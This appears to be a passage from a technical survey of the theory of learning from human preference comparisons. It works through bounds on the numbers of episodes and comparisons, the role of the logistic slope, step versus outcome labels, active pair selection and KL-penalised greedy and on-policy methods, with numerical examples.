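The interface in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, described earlier, requests comparisons for a trajectory $\tau$ only when the remaining reward functions differ on its reward. People then compare $\tau$ many times with a fixed trajectory $\tau_0$, which comes from a single run of a random policy. The interface converts the win rate into a reward gap and deletes the reward functions that fit the measured gaps badly.

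The interface needs only a limited number of these measurements. It makes one only when two reward functions that fit all the earlier measurements still disagree on a trajectory. The length of the longest possible sequence of such trajectories is the eluder dimension of the reward class. Up to logarithmic factors, it is $d$ for a linear reward with $d$ features and $|S||A|$ for a table with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions.

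For a table, with a standard algorithm as the learner, the interface needs at most the following numbers, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\frac{H^3|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^2|S|^2|A|^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{comparisons}.$$

Here α is the smallest slope of the logistic function, written γ in the bound for linear rewards. The smaller it is, the more votes a measurement takes. If the reward for one step lies between 0 and 1, α is 0.197 and $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26. (The slope shrinks exponentially as the reward range grows.)

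The two counts differ because episodes show where actions lead, while comparisons measure rewards. The comparison count contains $|S||A|$ twice, once because there can be that many measurements, and again because each measurement has to be more precise when there are more of them. The extra precision is needed because the interface adds up the measurements' squared errors before it deletes a function.

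With the 21 states and ten actions from above, $H=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bounds come to about 570,000 episodes and a billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Although the number of comparisons does not grow with the number of episodes, it can be much larger. In the tabular case, one factor of $|S||A|$ can be avoided by having people compare each state-action pair with one fixed pair, as in the star graph, until its estimated reward is accurate enough. This takes on the order of $H^2|S||A|/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, or about 5 million here.

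These counts assume that people compare single state-action pairs by their immediate reward. For whole trajectories, the interface needs on the order of $d^3/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, where $d$ is the eluder dimension. The same paper gives a specialised algorithm whose bound replaces $d^3$ with $H^2d$ times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. That bound also has a term for the difficulty of learning the transitions, which the interface's bound does not have.

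### When no number of comparisons is enough

The interface requires that the curve converting reward gaps into win rates be known and never flat. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* shows that both conditions matter, using a task with three final states. Action $b$ always leads to state 2, while action $a$ leads randomly to state 1 or state 3.

Suppose first that the curve is unknown. People prefer state 1 to state 2 in 70% of comparisons, state 2 to state 3 in 80%, and state 1 to state 3 in 90.3%. With the logistic function, rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 explain these numbers. So do rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3, with a curve that rises in a straight line up to a gap of 0.3 and about half as steeply after that. If the gamble gives state 1 with a probability of 61%, its expected reward is −0.024 in the logistic case and 0.005 in the other. Since $b$ earns 0 in both, the better action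 depends on the curve, and further comparisons can't reveal which curve is right. (The paper prints the odds of the gamble the other way round, which would make $b$ better in both cases.)

If people never make mistakes, state 1 always beats state 2, and state 2 always beats state 3. When the gamble is a fair coin toss, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 make $b$ the better action, while rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 make $a$ better. Both sets of rewards fit the comparisons perfectly, so the comparisons can't determine which action is better. Noise in the labels helps because a win rate of 95% indicates a larger gap in reward than a win rate of 55%.

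Both examples need an action with a random result. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the best policy for a prompt is to produce the best response, and the order of the responses is enough to identify it. The sizes of the reward gaps between responses matter again under a KL penalty, because the objective then weighs reward against distance from the base model.

### Exploring before anyone is asked

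The algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* collects all its trajectories before asking for feedback. It first learns a model of the transitions, then uses the model to pick pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. It runs each pair once. After people compare the resulting trajectories, it fits a linear reward and computes the best policy for it.

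When the transitions form a table and the reward has $d$ features, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|\,d+d^2/\alpha^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{pairs of trajectories}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{human labels},$$

leaving out the horizon and the sizes of the features and weights. The term $|S|^2|A|d$ is the cost of learning where actions lead. The trajectories themselves show that, so nobody has to label them for this purpose. An earlier algorithm, which asked for a label on every pair as it explored, needed as many labels as pairs of trajectories.

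With 1,000 states, ten actions, 20 features, α = 0.197 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 20 billion pairs of trajectories but only about a million labels. The number of labels stays this low only when the reward has few features. In a table, every state-action pair has its own feature, so $d$ is 10,000 and the number of labels rises to about 260 billion. That number still doesn't depend on the transitions, but it does depend on the number of states, because adding states adds reward features.

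### Doing without a reward model, or asking less often

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents BSAD, an algorithm that learns a policy without estimating a reward. BSAD starts at the last step and compares the actions in each state until one is clearly preferred. It then moves back a step and does the same, following each action with the best choices it has already found for later steps. The policy is complete once BSAD has chosen the actions for the first step.

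The action that wins more comparisons may not have the higher average reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with 10% probability and 0.9 otherwise, while another always gives 1. The first averages 1.81 but loses 90% of single comparisons. In BSAD, people therefore judge which of two batches of trajectories is better on average. Batches of seven are enough for the first action to win more often, because a batch from it has a 52% chance of containing at least one reward of 10, which raises the batch's average above 1. In an experiment on a similar task, Zhang and colleagues found that BSAD ended up with a worse policy with batches of two or four and the best one with large batches.

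Their bound on the number of episodes is proportional to $|S||A|^3H^3M$, where $M$ is the batch size, and inversely proportional to both the square of the preferred action's margin over 50% and the square of the chance of reaching the least accessible state. They conclude that RLHF is "almost no harder" than ordinary reinforcement learning. But their judges never make a mistake about which batch has the higher average. Each question also requires someone to examine $2M$ trajectories, so the number of questions understates the human work.

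Other methods keep the reward model and limit the number of questions. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives an algorithm that runs its newest policy and the previous one in every round. It draws random reward functions from a distribution around its current estimate, and requests a human comparison only when these functions give sufficiently different values for the reward gap between the two trajectories. Lowering the threshold for this difference leads to more questions and less regret. For any $b$ between 0 and 1/2, regret of order $T^{1-b}$ over $T$ rounds requires on the order of $T^{2b}$ comparisons, and an existing lower bound shows that this trade-off is the best possible in $T$.

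With a million rounds and $b=1/4$, the bounds give about 1,000 comparisons and a total regret of about 32,000, ignoring constants and other factors. Setting $b=1/2$ reduces the regret to 1,000 but requires a comparison in every round. The average regret per round is $T^{-b}$, so the number of comparisons is again proportional to one over the squared error. The ignored factors can be large. For example, the bound on comparisons contains $d^4$, which is 160,000 for 20 features.

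Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, reduce the number of human comparisons by keeping the estimated reward fixed over many policy updates. In one of their experimental settings, the algorithm has 30 phases, each with 2,500 comparisons and 100 policy updates. By their formula, this takes 75,000 comparisons and about 15 million trajectories, or roughly one comparison for every 200 trajectories. This ratio follows from the choice to freeze the reward for 100 updates and doesn't show how few comparisons would be enough. In their guarantee, the part of the error that comes from human labels falls only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

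### How hard ordinary reinforcement learning already is

The claim that RLHF is hardly harder than ordinary reinforcement learning is well supported if difficulty is measured by the number of episodes. For the interface, the claim requires that the reward class contains the true reward, that the preference curve is known and has enough slope, and that rewards are simple enough for measurements of some trajectories to determine the rewards of the others. BSAD instead assumes that judges make no errors and that a single policy is best from every state onwards. Zhang and colleagues note that without some such structure, learning from general trajectory rewards may take on the order of $|A|^H$ samples, which for text is the number of possible responses.

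The claim that RLHF is no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning is also only relative, and both can be infeasible. When states are text prefixes, the table for a single prompt and 100-token responses has about $10^{470}$ entries. The bound on episodes is even larger, so the learner would do no worse by trying every response. An exact reward for every token would not change this, because the learner would still have to try the tokens.

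A reward with few features reduces the number of comparisons needed, but the earlier bounds for linear rewards, which treat the response as one choice, had already removed the dependence on the number of responses. Reward-agnostic exploration adds little for text because the effect of appending a token is known in advance, so there are no transitions to learn. Describing a response token by token is more likely to save human work if people give feedback on parts of the response.

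### Labels on whole trajectories and on single steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that labels on single steps have a limited advantage over labels on whole trajectories when trajectories share states. Developers have paid people to mark mathematical solutions line by line, expecting step labels to be far more informative because a label on a whole trajectory doesn't show which step was responsible for the result.

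With whole-trajectory labels, errors in the learned reward can cancel, but they are harmless if the total is right for every trajectory. For example, the learned reward could be 5 too high for the first half of every trajectory and 5 too low for the second half. Suppose two first halves, A and B, lead to the same state, and two second halves, C and D, start from it. If the totals are right for all four combinations, A and B must have the same error, and C and D must both have the opposite error. Every policy that combines these halves therefore gets the right total.

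For $n$ trajectories labelled with their total reward and a finite reward class $\mathcal R$, they bound the error in a policy's estimated value by a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures data coverage as the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. A similar bound holds for comparisons, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. The penalty for using whole trajectories is at most polynomial in $H$, but it can still be large, because the number of labels implied by the formula contains $H^3$, which is a million for 100 steps.

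Suppose a task has three steps with ten actions each, every action at a step leads to the same next state, and the actions in the data were chosen uniformly at random. A policy that always takes the same three actions takes each of them ten times as often as it appears in the data, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 10. The policy produces its one trajectory 1,000 times as often as it appears in the data, and older bounds contain this larger ratio. When states are text prefixes, however, the last state-action pair contains the whole response, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is also 1,000. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level language models. For text, the theorem still gives similar bounds for the two kinds of label, but only because both bounds contain a ratio that can be as large as the number of responses.

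Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a comparable result for a learner that explores. When function classes have about $d$ parameters and each whole trajectory gets one reward, on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,dH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. That is about $H$ times as many as with a reward for each step. Comparisons of trajectories give the same rate, apart from a factor that depends on the preference curve. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is a coverage ratio like $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, but for the best possible data distribution. In the ten-token example, it is 1,000 with prefix states and no restriction on the policy.

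They also construct two-step tasks in which, even with known transitions, a learner given only total rewards needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$, while one given the reward for each step needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Learning from total rewards in these tasks is as hard as a known problem in which almost every action earns the same reward, so most outcomes give no information about which actions are good. Another of their examples shows that fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration can fail however long the learner continues, because the fitted reward may keep it away from the informative trajectories. Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing the reward and value functions jointly.

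In practice, step labels have done better on mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used a large reward model in place of human labellers and collected between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. Reward models trained on step labels were significantly better than those trained on outcomes at every dataset size. However, the datasets being compared had the same number of solutions, not the same number of labels. A solution with ten steps can supply ten step labels but only one outcome label, so the result does not show that step labels are better for the same amount of human work. Jia and colleagues suggest that such gaps probably come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcome labels, though their theorem is too weak to establish this for text.

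Step labels need not come from people. A developer can estimate the expected outcome from a partial solution by letting a model complete it many times and checking how often the final answer is right. A step's advantage is how much it increases the expected outcome. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage preserves the best policy, whichever policy produces the completions. Rewarding each step by the expected outcome itself can lead to a worse policy, because the sum over steps counts late rewards more often than early ones.

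*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* also studies comparisons of single steps, where people see two actions in the same state and judge which would turn out better if the best choices followed. The slope α then depends on how much reward one bad action can lose instead of on the total reward, so labels can stay informative even when trajectories are long. But the judge has to know what the best continuation would achieve. This is realistic for a chess expert looking at a move, but much less so for someone choosing between two tokens in the middle of a sentence.

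*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judge models trained only on outcomes also improved at checking individual steps. The benefit was larger for mathematics than for agent tasks, where a correct step is less directly connected to final success. It also depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging outcomes but later got worse at judging steps, while a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both.

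## Which pairs to compare, and how far the policy may move

Most of the bounds so far contain the slope of the logistic function, and the worked examples kept its effect small by assuming that rewards lie close together. When the reward range is wide, the slope can matter more than the number of features or states. How much it matters depends on which pairs people compare, and a learner that collects comparisons during training can choose those pairs. The learner can also keep its policy close to the base model, which changes how fast the error falls.

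### Why a lopsided comparison teaches little

The slope of the logistic function falls from 0.25 between equally good responses to about 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Verdicts also become less noisy as the gap grows, which partly offsets this drop. With both effects included, the information a comparison gives about the gap is proportional to the slope. A comparison at a gap of 10 therefore gives about 5,500 times less information than one between equally good responses.

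Suppose a developer has two good responses, A with a reward of 10 and B with a reward of 9, and compares each with a weak response whose reward is 0. A loses about 4.5 comparisons in 100,000 and B about 12. The developer needs roughly 150,000 of these comparisons to tell which response is better with a 5% chance of error. Comparing A directly with B takes only about ten, because A wins 73% of the time. Each time the weak response's reward drops by another point, the indirect method needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons, while the direct method still needs about ten.

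Developers create this problem when they always compare the current policy with the same weak opponent, such as the base model. The verdicts are informative at first, but once the policy wins almost every time, they hardly show whether it is still improving.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in earlier bounds to the same cause. Comparisons directly limit the error in predicted win probabilities, and a proof has to convert this into an error in rewards:

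$$\text{error in reward}\;\approx\;\frac{\text{error in win probability}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})}.$$

When the gap can be as large as the reward range $R_{\max}$, the division can multiply the error by a factor of order $e^{R_{\max}}$. Because errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, the number needed can grow by a factor of order $e^{2R_{\max}}$. In 2024, Xie and co-authors asked whether any online algorithm could avoid this exponential growth, and suspected that none could.

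The agreement between InstructGPT's labellers pointed to a typical gap of 1.6, but $R_{\max}$ is the largest gap, and some gaps are much wider. When a question has a single correct answer, nearly everyone prefers it to a wrong one, and a win rate of 99.9% corresponds to a gap of 6.9.

### A stronger opponent at every stage

A learner that collects its own comparisons has to try responses whose quality is still uncertain. The standard way to ensure this is optimism. Among reward functions that fit the verdicts about equally well, the learner favours one under which the best policy has a high value. The policy then tries the responses that this function rates highly, and new verdicts correct the estimate if it was too high. Earlier optimistic methods, including XPO by Xie and co-authors, measure this value in reward.

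Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, measures it as a probability of winning. It picks the reward function that maximises

$$\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)-r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\big].$$

The first term is the usual log-likelihood. In the second, $y$ comes from the best KL-penalised policy for $r$, $y'$ comes from an opponent policy, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the learner gains almost nothing by inflating the reward of a response it already expects to win.

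The other change is to the opponent. Training is divided into about $R_{\max}$ intervals, and the opponent stays fixed within each. The opponent is the base model in the first interval, and in each later interval it is the policy from the end of the previous one.

A lemma explains why a good opponent removes the exponential. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $y$ the policy's response and $y'$ the opponent's. If $y$ is better than $y'$ by at most 1, then

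$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(y)\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^*\succ y')-P(y\succ y')\big].$$

To see why, let $D$ be the left-hand side. Replacing $y$ by $y^*$ raises the lead over $y'$ by $D$, from at most 1 to at least 0, since nothing beats $y^*$. If $D\le1$, the whole rise is between −1 and 2, where the slope is at least 0.105, so the win probability increases by at least $0.105D$. If $D>1$, the rise covers at least one full unit within that range, so it increases by at least 0.105. Either way the increase is at least $0.105D/R_{\max}$ (they take $R_{\max}\ge1$), which is more than the lemma requires.

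The lemma fails when the opponent is much worse than the policy, as the base model may well be. But the policy learns to beat its opponent nearly as often as the best response would, so if the best response almost always wins, the policy must be clearly better than the opponent. The proof shows that, on all but a small fraction of prompts, each interval lowers the limit on how far the opponent can fall short of the best response by 1. After about $R_{\max}$ intervals, the opponent is within 1 of the best response on nearly every prompt, and the lemma applies.

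The resulting theorem guarantees a suboptimality of at most ε with probability at least $1-\delta$ after a number of comparisons of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to further logarithms. The lemma contributes one factor of $R_{\max}$ to the error, adding up the failures over the intervals contributes a second, and the reward lost on the prompts that still fail contributes a third. Squaring gives the sixth power, and the number of intervals makes it the seventh.

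A seventh power is steep, and at moderate ranges it is no improvement on the exponential:

| Reward range | Win rate at the largest gap | $R_{\max}^7$ | $e^{2R_{\max}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 78,000 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10 million | 485 million |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 1.3 billion | 2 × 10^17 |

These figures leave out constants, so the crossover at a range of about 7 is only approximate. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in $d$ known features, though Chen and colleagues relax this in an extension. It also assumes that the optimal policy's KL divergence from the base model is limited, so it doesn't help when the base model never produces the best response.

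Their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with an existing reward model in place of human labellers. The full bonus requires generating new responses throughout each update, which was too slow, so they used a simplified bonus that lowers the probability of the opponent's responses. The results after the third round were:

| Measure | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
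|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

The reward model that supplied the training labels was also the judge in the first two rows. SE-POPO leads in every row, but often by less than a percentage point, and the results are reported without error margins. The experiments did not vary the reward range, so they don't test the theorem's main claim.

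Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent more directly. They ran iterative DPO twice, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of them from the base model. After two rounds, the policies beat the base model almost equally often (87.0% and 86.8% of the time), but the first had the higher average reward (−3.35 against −4.09). The win rate against this weak opponent no longer reflected the difference in quality. In the third round, the first policy's rewards kept rising while the second's hardly changed. (The paper's table reverses the third-round averages, but its text and main results support this reading.)

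### Spending labels on undecided pairs

SE-POPO determines which policies to sample from, but the individual pairs are random. A developer who already has a pool of response pairs can choose which ones to send to labellers, which is called active selection. Most methods use a rule from classical experimental design. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair's reward gap.

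Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such rules consider only how wide each confidence interval is, and ignore where it lies. An estimated gap between 1 and 5 is very uncertain, yet it leaves no doubt about which response is better. A gap between −0.1 and 0.3 is known far more precisely but leaves the order open. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

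$$\text{half-width of the interval}-|\text{estimated gap}|.$$

The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the second pair gets the next label.

They work out an example with $d$ pairs, each with its own unknown gap. All the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The number of labels needed to settle a pair is proportional to one over its squared gap. A rule based on width spreads its labels almost evenly until the hardest pair is settled, so it needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule stops collecting labels for the easy pairs early, so it needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

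For pairs that share features, they give a second algorithm with a general bound. Let $z$ be the feature difference of a pair, and let $H_\lambda$ be the information from one label when a share $\lambda_z$ of labels goes to each pair. The leading term in the number of labels is, up to logarithms,

$$\rho^*=\min_\lambda\max_z\frac{z^\top H_\lambda^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap and the denominator is the true gap squared, so $\rho^*$ describes the best allocation for someone who already knew the answers. It adapts to the problem, whereas earlier guarantees for active selection depended only on quantities like the number of features. The full bound has further terms for an initial survey of the pool. The algorithm also repeats all its queries at the end, because the confidence bound in the proof is valid only for pairs chosen without using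 earlier verdicts on them.

Zhao and Jun prove that no method can improve on the leading term by more than logarithmic factors and a factor of $1/(8\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the slope at the largest gap in the pool. This factor is 2.8 if the largest gap is 3, but about 2,750 if it is 10. The guarantee of near-optimality is therefore strong only when the reward range is small.

On HH-RLHF, with features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, the greedy rule produced more accurate reward models on average over 50 runs than five other rules. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps did badly at first and later caught up. The greedy rule also did best overall when the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, although some confidence intervals included zero.

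Whether these are the right labels to collect depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun want the order of every pair in the pool, so they use most of their labels on near-ties. But a policy that gets a near-tie wrong loses almost nothing, as with the exact ranking earlier. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model that finds the best response may still confuse the second with the third, and that this matters for alignment. They leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the trained policy.

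Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, measure the final decision directly. In prompt routing, a system sends each prompt to whichever of $K$ language models should answer it best. Their method compares two models' answers to a prompt with probability proportional to the estimated $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first model wins. This is the variance of the verdict, and under the Bradley–Terry model it equals the logistic slope. A pair with an estimated $p$ of 50% gets 2.8 times as many comparisons as a pair with an estimated $p$ of 90%.

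They also prove a limit on what any choice of pairs can achieve. For every algorithm there is a problem on which the expected suboptimality after $T$ comparisons is at least

$$c\,\sqrt{V}\,\sqrt{\frac{d_N}{T}}.$$

Here $V$ depends on how much the models' scores vary and how noisy the verdicts are. The Natarajan dimension $d_N$ measures how flexible the available routing rules are. It is the largest number of prompts for which one can pick two models per prompt so that, for every combination of choices between them, some rule makes those choices.

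The proof takes $d_N$ such prompts, all equally common, and on each one makes one of the two named models better by a margin $\Delta=\sqrt{d_N/T}$. Each prompt comes up about $T/d_N$ times, which is too few to identify the better model reliably, even if every comparison is between those two. A constant fraction of the choices are therefore wrong, and each wrong choice is worse than the right one by $\Delta$. With $d_N=100$ and 10,000 comparisons, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and halving it takes 40,000 comparisons. Choosing pairs cleverly can improve the constant, but it cannot change this square-root rate in the worst case.

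Their upper bound has the same order up to logarithms, but the constants differ greatly. With five models and win rates between 10% and 90%, $c$ is about 8 × 10^−8, while one constant in the upper bound is about 4 × 10^7. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, their sampling method did better than choosing pairs uniformly. The advantage was smaller when they fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons, and some rival selection rules did worse than uniform sampling.

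### What changes when the policy must stay near the base model

Each of these results measures a policy by its true reward alone. RLHF normally trains with a KL penalty, and counting the penalty as part of the goal makes the problem easier. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $\beta=1/\eta$, so a larger $\eta$ gives the policy more freedom. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective for a reward function $r$ multiplies the base model's probability of each response by $e^{\eta r(x,y)}$, then divides by the average of that factor over the base model's responses. The factor and its average both lie between 1 and $e^\eta$, so the ratio of the new probability to the old one lies between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^\eta$. With $\eta=1$, a response that the base model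 gives with 1% probability has between 0.37% and 2.7% probability under every candidate for the best policy. Because the penalty keeps the policy random in this way, a learner that samples from any candidate keeps seeing every response that another might favour, and so explores without optimism.

The penalty also makes small errors cheaper. By the identity behind the exact solution of the penalised objective, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the optimum $\pi_\beta$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. If $\pi$ is the best policy for an estimate $\hat r$ that is close to the truth, then

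$$\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\;\approx\;\frac\eta2\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big].$$

With a penalty, the loss is proportional to the square of the error in the estimated gap. For example, if the base model gives two responses equally often, the true gap between their rewards is 0.2, and η = 1, then estimating the gap as 0.3 gives a loss of 0.0012, and estimating it as 0.25 gives a loss of 0.0003. Without a penalty, the policy always picks the response with the higher estimated reward, and it loses the whole gap when that response is the worse one. In the hardest cases, the gap is about as large as the estimation error, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to the error.

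Squared errors fall as $1/n$, so the number of comparisons needed offline grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this factor is 100 instead of 10,000. Online, the loss in round $t$ is of order $1/t$, and the total over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. Over a million rounds, the sum of $1/t$ is about 14, while the sum of $1/\sqrt t$, the rate without a penalty, is about 2,000.

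Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling achieves both rates. In every round the algorithm draws one response from its current policy and one from the base model, asks for a verdict, refits the reward by maximum likelihood and adopts the best penalised policy for that estimate. "Greedy" means that it takes the estimate at face value, with no bonus or pessimism. Its regret is of order

$$e^{\eta}\,d\,\log(|\mathcal R|\,T/\delta),$$

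where $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class. Earlier algorithms had matched the logarithmic regret with optimism and the $1/\varepsilon$ rate with pessimism, but these require costly optimisation. Wu and colleagues also extend both rates to preferences that no single reward function can explain.

Chen and colleagues warn about drawing the second response from the base model. It does little harm here because the largest possible reward gap is 1, where the logistic function still has a slope of 0.197. With a wider range of rewards, the flat part of the function would matter, and the factor $e^\eta$ would become $e^{\eta R_{\max}}$.

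### The price of the fast rate

An obvious objection is that the number of comparisons grows exponentially with $\eta$. Wu and colleagues' offline theorem requires $6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ comparisons of the base model's own responses. The next table gives this number for a million candidate reward functions, δ = 5% and ε = 0.01. The last column gives the reward that the exact penalised optimum loses, in the earlier example of two responses with a gap of 0.2, because it still sometimes produces the worse one.

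| η | β | Largest change in a probability | Comparisons required | Reward lost by the penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 200,000 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 148 times | 3 billion | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 22,000 times | 130 trillion | 0.024 |

With η = 1, the theorem requires a practical number of comparisons, but the target policy is barely better than the untrained base model. It loses 0.09 on this pair, compared with 0.1 for the base model. Raising η improves the target but makes the guarantee useless. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard implementations set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts η at 10 or more.

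More generally, the true reward of the penalised optimum can fall short of the best policy's by as much as the KL divergence between the best policy and the base model, divided by η. If the base model gives the best response 1% of the time, this divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 then requires η = 46, and the bound contains a factor of about 10^40. The $1/\varepsilon$ rate therefore holds for a fixed penalty. A developer who wants to be within ε of the highest true reward has to weaken the penalty as ε shrinks, so the older $1/\varepsilon^2$ bounds are a better guide.

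The exponential factor probably overstates the difficulty in practice. If the base model already gives good responses 1% of the time, no policy can make them more than 100 times as likely, and when η is large, that limit is far below $e^\eta$. Wu and colleagues attribute the factor to dropping optimism and pessimism. In simulations with six responses, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than the optimistic methods, and its regret grew at a similar rate. But those simulations used η = 1, where the factor is only 2.7, so they don't show what happens under the weak penalties that developers use.

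### When only the top response counts

A developer may use the penalised policy to collect data but care only about which response the reward model ranks first, for example when the system generates several responses and shows the user the best one. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) analyses greedy learning for this case, defining the loss as the reward of the truly best response minus the reward of the one ranked first. Offline, on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons are enough to bring the expected loss below ε. Online, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the learner continues.

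The earlier calculation for two responses with a gap of 0.2 shows why. The majority of $n$ verdicts is wrong with probability at most $e^{-n/200}$, so the expected loss is at most $0.2\,e^{-n/200}$. About 600 comparisons bring this bound down to 0.01, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 460. Once the errors in the estimated rewards are too small to change the order, further accuracy doesn't matter.

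This is compatible with Roy and colleagues' lower bound, where the margin shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, because Kang fixes a positive minimum margin before letting the number of comparisons grow. He assumes that on every prompt, and for every reward function in the class, the best response's reward exceeds every other response's by at least this minimum. The constants in the theorem depend on the minimum margin and can be very large when it is small.

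The condition is hard to satisfy for text. Changing one unimportant word in the best paragraph usually gives another paragraph that is almost as good, and no labeller could rank the two. Kang suggests reading the condition as applying only to candidates that differ enough for users to notice. This reading is reasonable for a short list of distinct answers, but the theorem as stated covers every response that the base model can produce.

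Kang's simulation has six possible responses and a margin of at least 0.27 for every prompt. He searched through 47 randomly generated problems to find one with so clear a margin. The online learner's loss per round was close to zero well before round 100, for η of 1, 2 and 3. In the offline version, with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the falling loss better than a curve proportional to $1/n$ (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale). Kang acknowledges that the simulation's reward class violates the margin condition, because it includes a function that rates all responses equally. The fast decline therefore doesn't seem to require every assumption of the theorem.

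### Fresh pairs from the current policy

Sampling from the current policy has a further advantage, which Kim and colleagues call coverage improvement. Each batch of comparisons brings the policy closer to the target, the best policy under the KL penalty. Its next responses then resemble the target's more closely, so comparing them is more informative. Kim and colleagues analyse on-policy DPO, which repeatedly generates pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, and fits the policy to the new batch with the usual DPO loss.

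Their policies reweight the base model's probabilities by $e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)}$, where $\phi$ is a list of known features and the weights $\theta$ have length at most $R$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is, roughly, the largest factor by which the target's responses vary more than the base model's in any direction of feature space. It can be as large as $e^R$. To get within ε of the target's weights, the two ways of collecting comparisons need on the order of

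$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{offline}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac R\varepsilon\Big)\ \text{on-policy}.$$

The first is a lower bound for any method limited to pairs from the base model, and the second is an upper bound for on-policy DPO. Poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given precision offline, whereas on-policy it adds a separate number of comparisons, mostly at the start. With $R=10$ and $C=e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and leaving out constants, an error of 0.01 takes 220 million comparisons offline and one million on-policy. An error of 0.1 takes 2.2 million offline and 100,000 on-policy.

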